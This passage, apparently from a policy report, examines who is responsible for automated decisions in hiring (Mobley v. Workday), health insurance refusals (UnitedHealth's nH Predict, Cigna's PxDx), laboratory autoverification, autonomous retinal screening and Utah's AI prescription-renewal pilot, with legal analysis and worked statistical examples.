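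Lin also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discards those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its product plays no part in judging who should get the job. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did more than apply the employer's criteria.

Some of his claims failed. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers. Lin also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The remaining claim was disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

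The rejection at 1:50 a.m. made automation plausible at this early stage, but it cannot show what kind Workday used. The email would have arrived just as quickly if an employer had told the system to reject anyone without a particular certificate, and Workday's role would then have been closer to that of the spreadsheet.

In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to receive notice of the age claim and join it, in an *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Workday had argued that nobody belonged in such a group because the company did not recommend candidates. Lin pointed to Workday's website, which advertised "job recommendations", and to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which rates how well an applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low".

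She held that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. Under the group's definition, Workday has denied someone a recommendation if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the applicant automatically. She left the parties to work out which results count as a recommendation, for example whether a "good" match does. To seek an order stopping the practice, applicants needed to show only that they had lost the chance to compete on equal terms, not that they would have got the job.

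Early in 2026, Judge Lin decided that job applicants, not only employees, may bring disparate-impact claims over age. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court may still overturn her decision.

On 22 June Lin addressed California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. Under California law an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, and the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its Californian headquarters. An applicant can therefore sue the vendor without first proving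 a case against each employer.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action that could include millions of people. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 who had joined the age claim, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday says that each customer sets up the software differently, that most never used the skills-matching tool, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin will hear arguments on the class action in March 2027.

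Workday's argument is stronger now than it was in 2025, when Lin had to judge mainly the plaintiffs' allegations. If thousands of employers used different settings, one trial could not easily establish what happened to everyone. Even then, Workday may have taken part in some of the decisions while employers made the others alone.

American law as Lin has applied it is broader than *SCHUFA* in that a vendor can be responsible even if employers sometimes depart from its scores. It is narrower in that a rejected borrower in the EU can demand an explanation without alleging discrimination, whereas Mobley had to sue before he could learn much about how Workday's tools work.

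### The other 950 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. An outside company's software scores and ranks them, and the recruiter sees only the top 50. She reads their applications carefully and picks eight people to interview. The system emails a rejection to the 950 people ranked below the top 50. Who decided to reject them?

The recruiter never saw the 950 rejected applications, so she did not decide to reject them. The employer decided that 950 people would be rejected with their applications unread, and the ranking determined which 950, so responsibility is divided.

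| Choice | Who made it | What they should be able to explain |
|---|---|---|
| To read only 50 applications | The employer | Why it stopped at 50, and what it did to avoid missing good candidates |
| What the ranking rewards | The vendor, and the employer if it changed the settings | Why those qualities matter for the job, and whether the ranking disadvantages any group |
| Which eight of the 50 to interview | The recruiter | Her reasons for choosing them |

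The employer remains responsible to the applicants for the whole process because it has the authority to hire. The vendor's responsibility is in addition to the employer's. Blaming the recruiter for what happened to the 950 applicants she had no chance to consider would make her a moral crumple zone.

Under *SCHUFA*, the ranking itself is the decision. This is an easier case than OQ's because a rank below 50 always leads to rejection, whereas a low credit score almost always led to refusal.

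The 950 rejected applicants have been through an automated decision, even if a recruiter carefully reviewed the other 50. The ICO's draft guidance exempts simple rules that humans set in advance, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. A hospital that rejects every applicant without a nursing licence could rely on that exemption. The employer can't rely on it just because a human chose the number 50, since who gets rejected depends on the software's evaluation of each person.

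Letting the recruiter scroll down to the 51st applicant would change little if she never did so. The ICO requires her to use her power to consider applicants further down the list, not merely to have it.

An American court might count all 950 applicants outside the top 50 as people the software declined to recommend, depending on where the judge draws the line. They would still have to prove discrimination. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are over 40, and only ten of them reach the top 50. The software has then let through 2.5 percent of the older applicants and 6.7 percent of the younger ones. A rejected applicant could not see this gap from a single email, but the employer could, and the vendor might see the same pattern at hundreds of employers. Workday told Lin, however, that its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data. Employers and vendors should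 agree in their contract who will compare these rates, because otherwise each may assume the other is doing it.

The recruiter could also read a random 50 of the 950 without knowing their ranks. If she would have interviewed five of them, the software has probably hidden about 95 good candidates, though with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 200. The employer would learn whether the ranking is any good, but the other 900 decisions would still have no human involvement.

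### Is the permissive British approach better?

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the British change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A UK company can now automate most significant decisions without a contract, a specific law or the person's consent, as long as it offers the safeguards in Article 22C.

The practical argument for this is the number of applications. The ICO says in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) that automation can help employers handle large numbers of them quickly and consistently. At two minutes each, reading the other 950 applications would take nearly 32 hours, and the last hundred might not get much attention. The study of bail judges who did worse than an algorithm also suggests that human review doesn't always improve decisions.

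The new law may also encourage companies to be honest about automation. A company that faces a ban on automated decisions has a reason to add a nominal reviewer and claim that a human decided. If the law lets it automate, it can admit that software made the decision and assign its reviewers to contested cases, where they are useful. The company remains responsible when it automates. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the regulator's warning that companies must still protect personal data when their AI acts autonomously.

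The British safeguards work only if the rejected person contests the decision, whereas the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Many job applicants do not know that employers use AI to screen them, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*. Employers are supposed to tell them, but an employer that does not realise its decisions are automated, which the ICO found to be common, will not do so.

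Enforcement may not make up for this. Critics accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of complaints and threatened it with legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

The EU may relax its own rule, though to a lesser extent. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Companies would still need to qualify for one of the three exceptions. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both approve the change.

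The British approach suits credit better than hiring. A borrower who learns that the agency has recorded a debt she never owed can have it corrected and reapply, and the bank will still have money to lend. But a job applicant who wins a review after three months will probably find that someone else has the job.

Parliament could forbid employers to reject anyone by software alone, much as some American rules allow only a clinician to decide that a health insurer will refuse care. Someone would then have to read all 950 applications, and many employers would probably read them badly. A less demanding rule would make employers send automated rejections at least a week before they offer anyone the job. Each rejection would include a notice that software ranked the application and a link to request a human reading. If 40 of the 950 applicants asked for one, the recruiter would need another 80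 minutes.

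## Health insurers and the refusal of treatment

American health insurers may refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but the rules generally require a doctor or another qualified clinician to make that decision. Insurers also use software to sort requests and to forecast how much care a patient will need. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit in federal court in Minnesota, patients and their families allege that a forecast replaced the clinician's decision. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, says its doctors made every refusal.

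### From a forecast to the last day of payment

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fell at home in Wisconsin in May 2022 and broke his leg and ankle. He was insured through UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plan, a private, taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people. After weeks of rest in a nursing facility he started physical therapy, and UnitedHealth paid for his stay from 1 July until 20 July, when it stopped, saying more days there were "not medically necessary". His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. When he appealed, UnitedHealth replied that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. He stayed in the facility, at a cost of $12,000 to $14,000 a month, until he died a year later, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

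A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, manages the care that patients receive after leaving hospital. Its program, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of about six million earlier patients. From these it estimates how long the patient will need care and when they should go home. The plaintiffs allege that this estimate became the date on which payment stopped:

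1. nH Predict forecasts the length of the stay.
2. Managers tell staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the forecast.
3. Staff who depart from the forecast face discipline or dismissal, even if the patient needs more care.
4. UnitedHealth stops paying at about the forecast date, whatever the patient's own doctor recommends.

On a 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to respond to a slow recovery, but if it applied to an average, they could keep one patient longer when another left early. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the allegation comes from an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which cited internal company documents.

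The plaintiffs do not say what nH Predict forecast for Lokken. They allege that patients rarely see these forecasts, and that staff refuse requests for them because the information is proprietary. Lokken's case therefore does not yet show that the program caused the refusal he disputes. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each refusal she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and that UnitedHealth would not tell her.

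### UnitedHealth's answer

The company's fullest reply is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but may not refuse it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is necessary refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all doctors. The medical director reviews the patient's records against Medicare's criteria and, according to the company, does not rely on nH Predict. The company says the program's purpose is to help families and staff prepare for the patient's return home, for example by ordering safety equipment. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the 1 percent target, the discipline and the alleged error rate.

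UnitedHealth acknowledges one link between the forecast and a possible refusal, which is that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. The company says the schedule depends on the coordinators' own clinical judgement. But if nobody reviews a patient's case until day 30, nobody will refuse further care on day 17. The program could therefore affect when payment stops even if a doctor considers every refusal with an open mind.

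A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so nH Predict may not be the cause.

### What the court will decide

Medicare patients must normally go through several levels of appeal before they can sue. Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota waived this requirement in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs had alleged that UnitedHealth sent patients a new refusal whenever they won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last level. If so, no patient could finish the process. Kell, for example, received her second refusal the day before she won her appeal against the first.

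Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how these plans decide what to cover. The two remaining claims are about the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" made decisions about their care. The question for the court is whether that was true, not whether the refusals were medically correct. UnitedHealth could therefore have broken its promise by letting a program decide, even if the program was perfectly accurate. The Québec judge who annulled the arbitration award reasoned similarly that the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen.

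The plaintiffs' main theory of damages, set out in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), is that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included a review they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins let it add this defence, as the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records.

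In March, an *Order* (2026) by Elkins in the same court had required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about why it developed nH Predict, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. The company must also produce evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors, but it does not have to disclose the source code. This division is sensible, because the code would show how the program makes a forecast, while the staff records may show whether employees could ignore a forecast without being penalized.

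The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). These dates may change because Elkins asked both sides in September to propose new ones. The court has not yet ruled on whether nH Predict determined any refusal.

### Is the error rate really 90 percent?

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. They base this on an allegation that patients win more than 90 percent of appeals, made "upon information and belief", which means that they believe it but have not yet proved it. UnitedHealth replies that the 90 percent figure seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, but that figure comes from research on plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, a different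 kind of insurance.

Even if both figures were right for UnitedHealth, they would not show how many refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests, 200 patients appeal and 180 of them win, but nobody checks the other 99,800 refusals.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals in total | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0.18% |
| 15 percent | 15,150 | 15.15% |
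| All | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The unchecked refusals pose the same problem as the detained defendants in the bail studies. The true rate of wrong refusals could be higher or lower than the rate among those appealed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make refusals look worse than they are. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and their refusals may be the worst.

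A higher appeal rate would only slightly narrow the range of possible error rates. The article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 percent and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. If every successful appeal exposed an error, between about 10 and 98 percent of the refusals were wrong. Even the lower figure means more than 300,000 wrong refusals in a year. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found a 97 percent reversal rate for appealed refusals of nursing care that naviHealth had processed. A rate above 90 percent is therefore plausible for naviHealth, but only for appealed refusals.

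A refusal overturned on appeal may still have been correct when the insurer made it. The patient's doctor may have sent better records later, or the insurer may have decided that the claim was not worth contesting. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in once an appeal reaches a judge, and if it does, those reversals are poor evidence of medical error. The patient's condition can also change between decisions. An outside reviewer found on 27 September 2023 that Kell still needed skilled nursing, and on 10 October that she no longer did. Both findings could be right, although she says she still could not walk.

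A random sample of the unappealed refusals would be far more informative. The insurer could draw 400 of the 99,800 and give the full medical records to independent doctors. It should mix in some approved cases and remove the forecasts, so that the doctors cannot tell what the insurer decided. If the doctors would have approved 60 of the 400 refused cases, the true error rate is probably between about 12 and 19 percent. Reviewing 400 refusals would narrow a range of almost 100 percentage points to about seven. UnitedHealth has offered the *Lokken* plaintiffs a sample of class members' records, which could be used this way if the selection is random. Someone would also have to compare the date of each refusal with the forecast to find out what the program contributed.

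### A signature every 1.2 seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at another large insurer, Cigna, had refused about 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, checks the diagnosis on a claim against a list of those for which Cigna covers the procedure. If the diagnosis is not on the list, the claim goes to a company doctor, who can sign off a batch of refusals without opening any patient's file.

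At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending two minutes on each would take 10,000 hours. No doctor can examine a case in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors signed the refusals without examining the cases. Such a review would fail the British test of meaningful human involvement.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, only matches codes and is not AI. It added that the software checks bills after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. Lokken, by contrast, had to pay to continue his treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may still have to pay the bill.

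If the list was good, most of the refusals may also have been correct. Whoever wrote the list made the real decision, but this was hidden because a doctor signed the refusals, which made it look as if someone had considered the individual patient.

Cigna soon faced several lawsuits over PxDx, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI*. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs in one of them asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

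### Why only a refusal needs a clinician

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an insurer's software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must consider the provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may still help to approve care. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025, though Nebraska's is weaker and only forbids using AI as the sole basis for a refusal.

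The rule guards against wrongly refusing necessary care, but it allows insurers to sometimes pay for unnecessary care. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for necessary care, and its software wrongly flags 100 of them for refusal. A clinician who reviews the flagged requests properly might approve 80, leaving 20 wrong refusals. If the software also approves 60 of 200 requests for unnecessary care, the insurer pays for all 60 because no clinician reviews them.

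Those 60 payments raise everyone's premiums a little, and some of the patients may have a procedure that does not help them. The rule also takes up clinicians' time, and patients may have to wait for an answer that software could have given immediately. The rule is usually worth these drawbacks, because a wrong refusal can seriously harm one person, whereas many people share the cost of an unnecessary scan. Insurers also have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals, but no such reason to look for wrong refusals that nobody appeals.

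The rule works only if the clinician actually examines the case. If the clinician in the example signed everything, all 100 wrong refusals would stand. UnitedHealth says its process already has the asymmetric form, in which coordinators can approve care but only doctors can refuse it. The plaintiffs allege that the doctors' role was only nominal. Doctors also signed Cigna's refusals. California's list of what the clinician must consider therefore matters more than the requirement that a clinician decide. A regulator could enforce the list by checking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they reject a proposed refusal.

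State laws like California's would probably not have helped Lokken, because Tunheim's reasoning suggests that federal law overrides them for Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules already require a doctor or other suitable professional to review any refusal made on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told insurers that they may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone.

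### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, seldom requires approval before treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, about one for every hundred patients, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026 CMS began a pilot, planned to run for six years, that expands these reviews in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

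Private technology companies review the treatments, with one contractor for each state. A provider can send in a request before treatment, or treat the patient first and have the contractor review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor's software, which may use AI, checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician working for the contractor can issue a refusal. The provider can then resubmit the request with more evidence, as often as it likes. It can also treat the patient anyway, submit the claim and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. A small clinic may be unwilling to treat a patient without knowing whether it will be paid, so a refusal can prevent the treatment even though it isn't final.

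CMS pays each contractor a share of what its reviews save Medicare, adjusted for the quality of its work. The clinician who signs a refusal therefore works for a company that profits from refusals. The Supreme Court was troubled by a similar conflict of interest in the 1936 coal case. WISeR is easier to defend because CMS writes the coverage rules, can audit the contractors and hears appeals through Medicare's usual process. These safeguards still depend on someone noticing a wrong refusal, and most patients in Medicare Advantage do not appeal refusals.

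CMS could judge whether the pilot works by having independent doctors check a random sample of each contractor's approvals and refusals. The amount saved cannot show this, since a wrong refusal saves as much as a right one, and neither can the number of appeals. CMS could then reduce each contractor's pay according to the share of refusals the doctors reject. The reduction would have to exceed what the contractor earned from those refusals. Otherwise the contractor would lose nothing by refusing whenever it was in doubt.

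## Laboratory results and prescriptions issued without a human check

A clinician generally has to sign an American insurer's refusal of care, but most routine blood results can reach a patient's record without anyone looking at them first. This practice, called autoverification, has been allowed for decades. More recently, regulators have let software diagnose an eye disease on its own, and Utah has begun testing whether software can renew prescriptions.

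### One potassium result

In a clinical laboratory, an analyser measures the sample and software compares the result with a list of rules. The software sends results that pass every rule to the patient's record and holds the rest for a medical technologist.

Suppose a laboratory measures a hospital patient's potassium at 5.9 millimoles per litre. Most adults have between about 3.5 and 5.1, and a very high level can stop the heart. Each laboratory sets its own limits, so the ones below are examples.

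| Rule | What the software finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser must have measured recent control samples, whose potassium is known, correctly | It did | Pass |
| The analyser must not have flagged a clot, a bubble or too little blood | No flags | Pass |
| The sample must not contain many burst red blood cells, which leak potassium | Very few | Pass |
| The result must be between 2.5 and 6.5 | 5.9 | Pass |
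| The result must be within 1.0 of the patient's last one | Yesterday's was 4.1, so it rose by 1.8 | Hold |

The technologist now looks for an explanation. Some collection tubes contain a potassium salt that stops blood clotting, and a little of it in the wrong tube raises the potassium and lowers the calcium. If this patient's calcium is impossibly low, the technologist rejects the sample and asks for a new one. If the calcium is normal, she may rerun the sample and release the result if it matches.

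If yesterday's potassium had been 5.0, the software would have released the 5.9 at once. The rules flag surprising results, so they miss errors that make a result look ordinary. For example, slight contamination might make a true potassium of 3.0 read as 4.0 in a patient who had 3.6 the day before. The result would pass every rule, and the doctor would see a normal potassium for someone who may need treatment. But a technologist would probably have released it too, because nothing about 4.0 looks wrong.

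### Who answers for the rules

Autoverification is a rule fixed in advance, like the university's exam mark. The laboratory's director makes the decision when she approves the limits, and the software carries it out thousands of times a day. Under the federal laboratory regulations, known as CLIA, a director may delegate duties but remains responsible for ensuring that they are performed properly. The laboratory may not report patients' results when its control samples fail. If it reports a wrong result, it must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a correction. The government can suspend or revoke the certificate of a laboratory that breaks these rules.

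The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes technical standards for laboratories, publishes guidelines on designing and testing autoverification rules. The College of American Pathologists, which inspects and accredits laboratories, requires the laboratory director's signed approval of the rules. Staff must test the rules before using them and again after any change that could affect them. For example, they might enter an invented potassium result of 5.9 after one of 4.1 and check that the software holds it. The laboratory also needs a way to suspend autoverification when something goes wrong. If the potassium controls fail, staff can switch off automatic release for potassium alone and recheck the results since the last good control.

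*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski, Davis and colleagues, 2014) reports that the share of results the laboratory released without a human check rose from 40 percent to 99.5 percent over 13 years. At 99.5 percent, a laboratory with 10,000 results a day would leave 50 for technologists to investigate. If they had to approve all 10,000, they would have only seconds for each and would probably miss more of the 50.

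A release rate does not measure the accuracy of the released results. In *Errors in a Stat Laboratory*, Carraro and Plebani (2007) confirmed 160 errors in 51,746 analyses at an Italian hospital, about 0.3 percent. About 62 percent of the errors arose before the analysis, when staff were ordering tests or collecting and handling samples. Because the 0.3 percent rate covers the laboratory's whole process, it gives only a rough idea of how often an autoverified result is wrong.

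### A diagnosis without an eye doctor

A doctor still has to interpret a potassium result, but the IDx-DR software, now sold by its maker as LumineticsCore, gives the diagnosis itself. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it as the first medical device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, it recommends referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another test in 12 months.

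The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes ran the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The FDA's analysis covers the 819 people with complete results.

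| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software advised another test in a year | 25 | 556 |

The software therefore found 87.4 percent of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5 percent of those without it (its specificity). The published paper gives 87.2 and 90.7 percent, adjusted because the researchers deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients. Both figures exceed the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent set before the trial, though with 198 diseased patients the true sensitivity could be as low as about 82 percent.

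An eye specialist will examine the 65 people whom the software referred unnecessarily and correct the mistake. The 25 whom it missed will not see a specialist unless they develop symptoms or the next year's test finds the disease. Until then, the false negatives go unnoticed because nobody has a reason to check them, as with an insurer's refusal that nobody appeals.

The FDA originally authorised the software only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes, had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and had their eyes photographed with one particular camera. The authorisation excluded people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need to see an eye doctor whatever the software finds. These limits matter because the trial's accuracy figures apply only to patients like those in the trial.

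The maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. This is sensible, because a family doctor who cannot read retinal images has no way to catch a mistake. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a similar policy in 2019, saying developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. The clinic still has to test the right patients and follow up the referrals.

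A specialist might find some of the 25 missed cases, but many patients never see a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI test at their clinic or to an ordinary referral. Everyone offered the AI test completed it, compared with 22 percent of those referred. The study measured attendance, and it used the test outside its authorised use because the participants, aged 8 to 21, were below the FDA's original minimum age.

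### Utah suspends a rule for Doctronic

The FDA reviewed the trial of IDx-DR before letting it diagnose patients on its own. Utah has instead let Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant and a telehealth service, serve patients while the state collects evidence.

In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", which the Utah Code (2024) defines as permitting someone to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, Doctronic's software may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription, and the state's licensing division will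 not treat this as unlawful practice. The office or the company may end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

The state can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

A renewal follows these steps:

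1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.
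5. The pharmacist receives the renewal, marked as coming from AI, and can also send it to a Doctronic doctor.

The software is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement lists about 190 common drugs, from allergy tablets to antidepressants, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

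The agreement gave the software authority in three phases. Doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals before they reached a pharmacy, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then a monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent. Renewals for blood pressure pills alone could have completed the first phase, allowing the software to renew blood thinners before doctors had checked any renewals of those drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened that phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals separately, and moving to the next phase still requires the office's approval.

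### Whose name is on the prescription

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor employed by the company, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner behind every order. But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber, so the doctor is less accountable than the office's description suggests. In the later phases, the software will issue prescriptions in the name of a doctor who has not seen them.

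This protects the doctor from becoming a moral crumple zone, which is fair if the doctor had no chance to stop the renewal, but someone else then has to answer for any mistake. The agreement preserves a patient's right to sue, and the office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's policy holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

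Doctronic's own terms of service, however, limited its liability. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, describes one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that Doctronic was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office now says that its agreements forbid companies to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The pilot had been running for months before the office proposed these changes, so an earlier patient might have had to challenge the clauses in court.

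### What doctors objected to

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at each refill, and that patients who renew without this review may stay on outdated treatment for years.

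The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce noted that the board's role is advisory, so its letter was only a recommendation. The department's main argument was that the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every refill. That was a fair reason not to suspend the first phase, but it does not justify the second, when the software will approve renewals before a doctor reviews them. The American College of Physicians objected specifically to AI approving renewals in this way.

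Missing records are a more specific problem. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not their kidney function, their blood pressure or a hospital doctor's note to stop a drug. In its memorandum, the office concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers, but argues that ordinary refills often lack a full review too. Clinics approve refills in batches with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill based on dispensing records alone. About 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring full records would exclude many of the people the pilot might help most. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and record why any of them declined.

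The comparison with ordinary care is partly fair, but an emergency refill covers a short gap until the patient reaches a doctor, while a patient could renew through Doctronic several times before the required visit. The memorandum also defends the drug list as leaving out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it proposes that patients have recent blood tests on file for the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone, both on the list at the time. The office later removed two other drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches.

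Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic would like to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe, one of its founders said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

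### The first five months

The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They thought 31 percent of the cases passed to them did not need a doctor.

When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises the agreement rate from 91 to 97 percent. This method can only raise the rate, because the second doctor didn't see the renewals that the first had approved and might have questioned some of them. A better comparison is in a slide deck from the State of Utah, which reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

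Agreement between the doctors and the software is also a weak test because the doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention failing kidneys, both would have approved the renewal, and the case would have counted as a success. Fuller records and checks on which patients later went to hospital would help to find such errors. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, but the office has begun an independent review.

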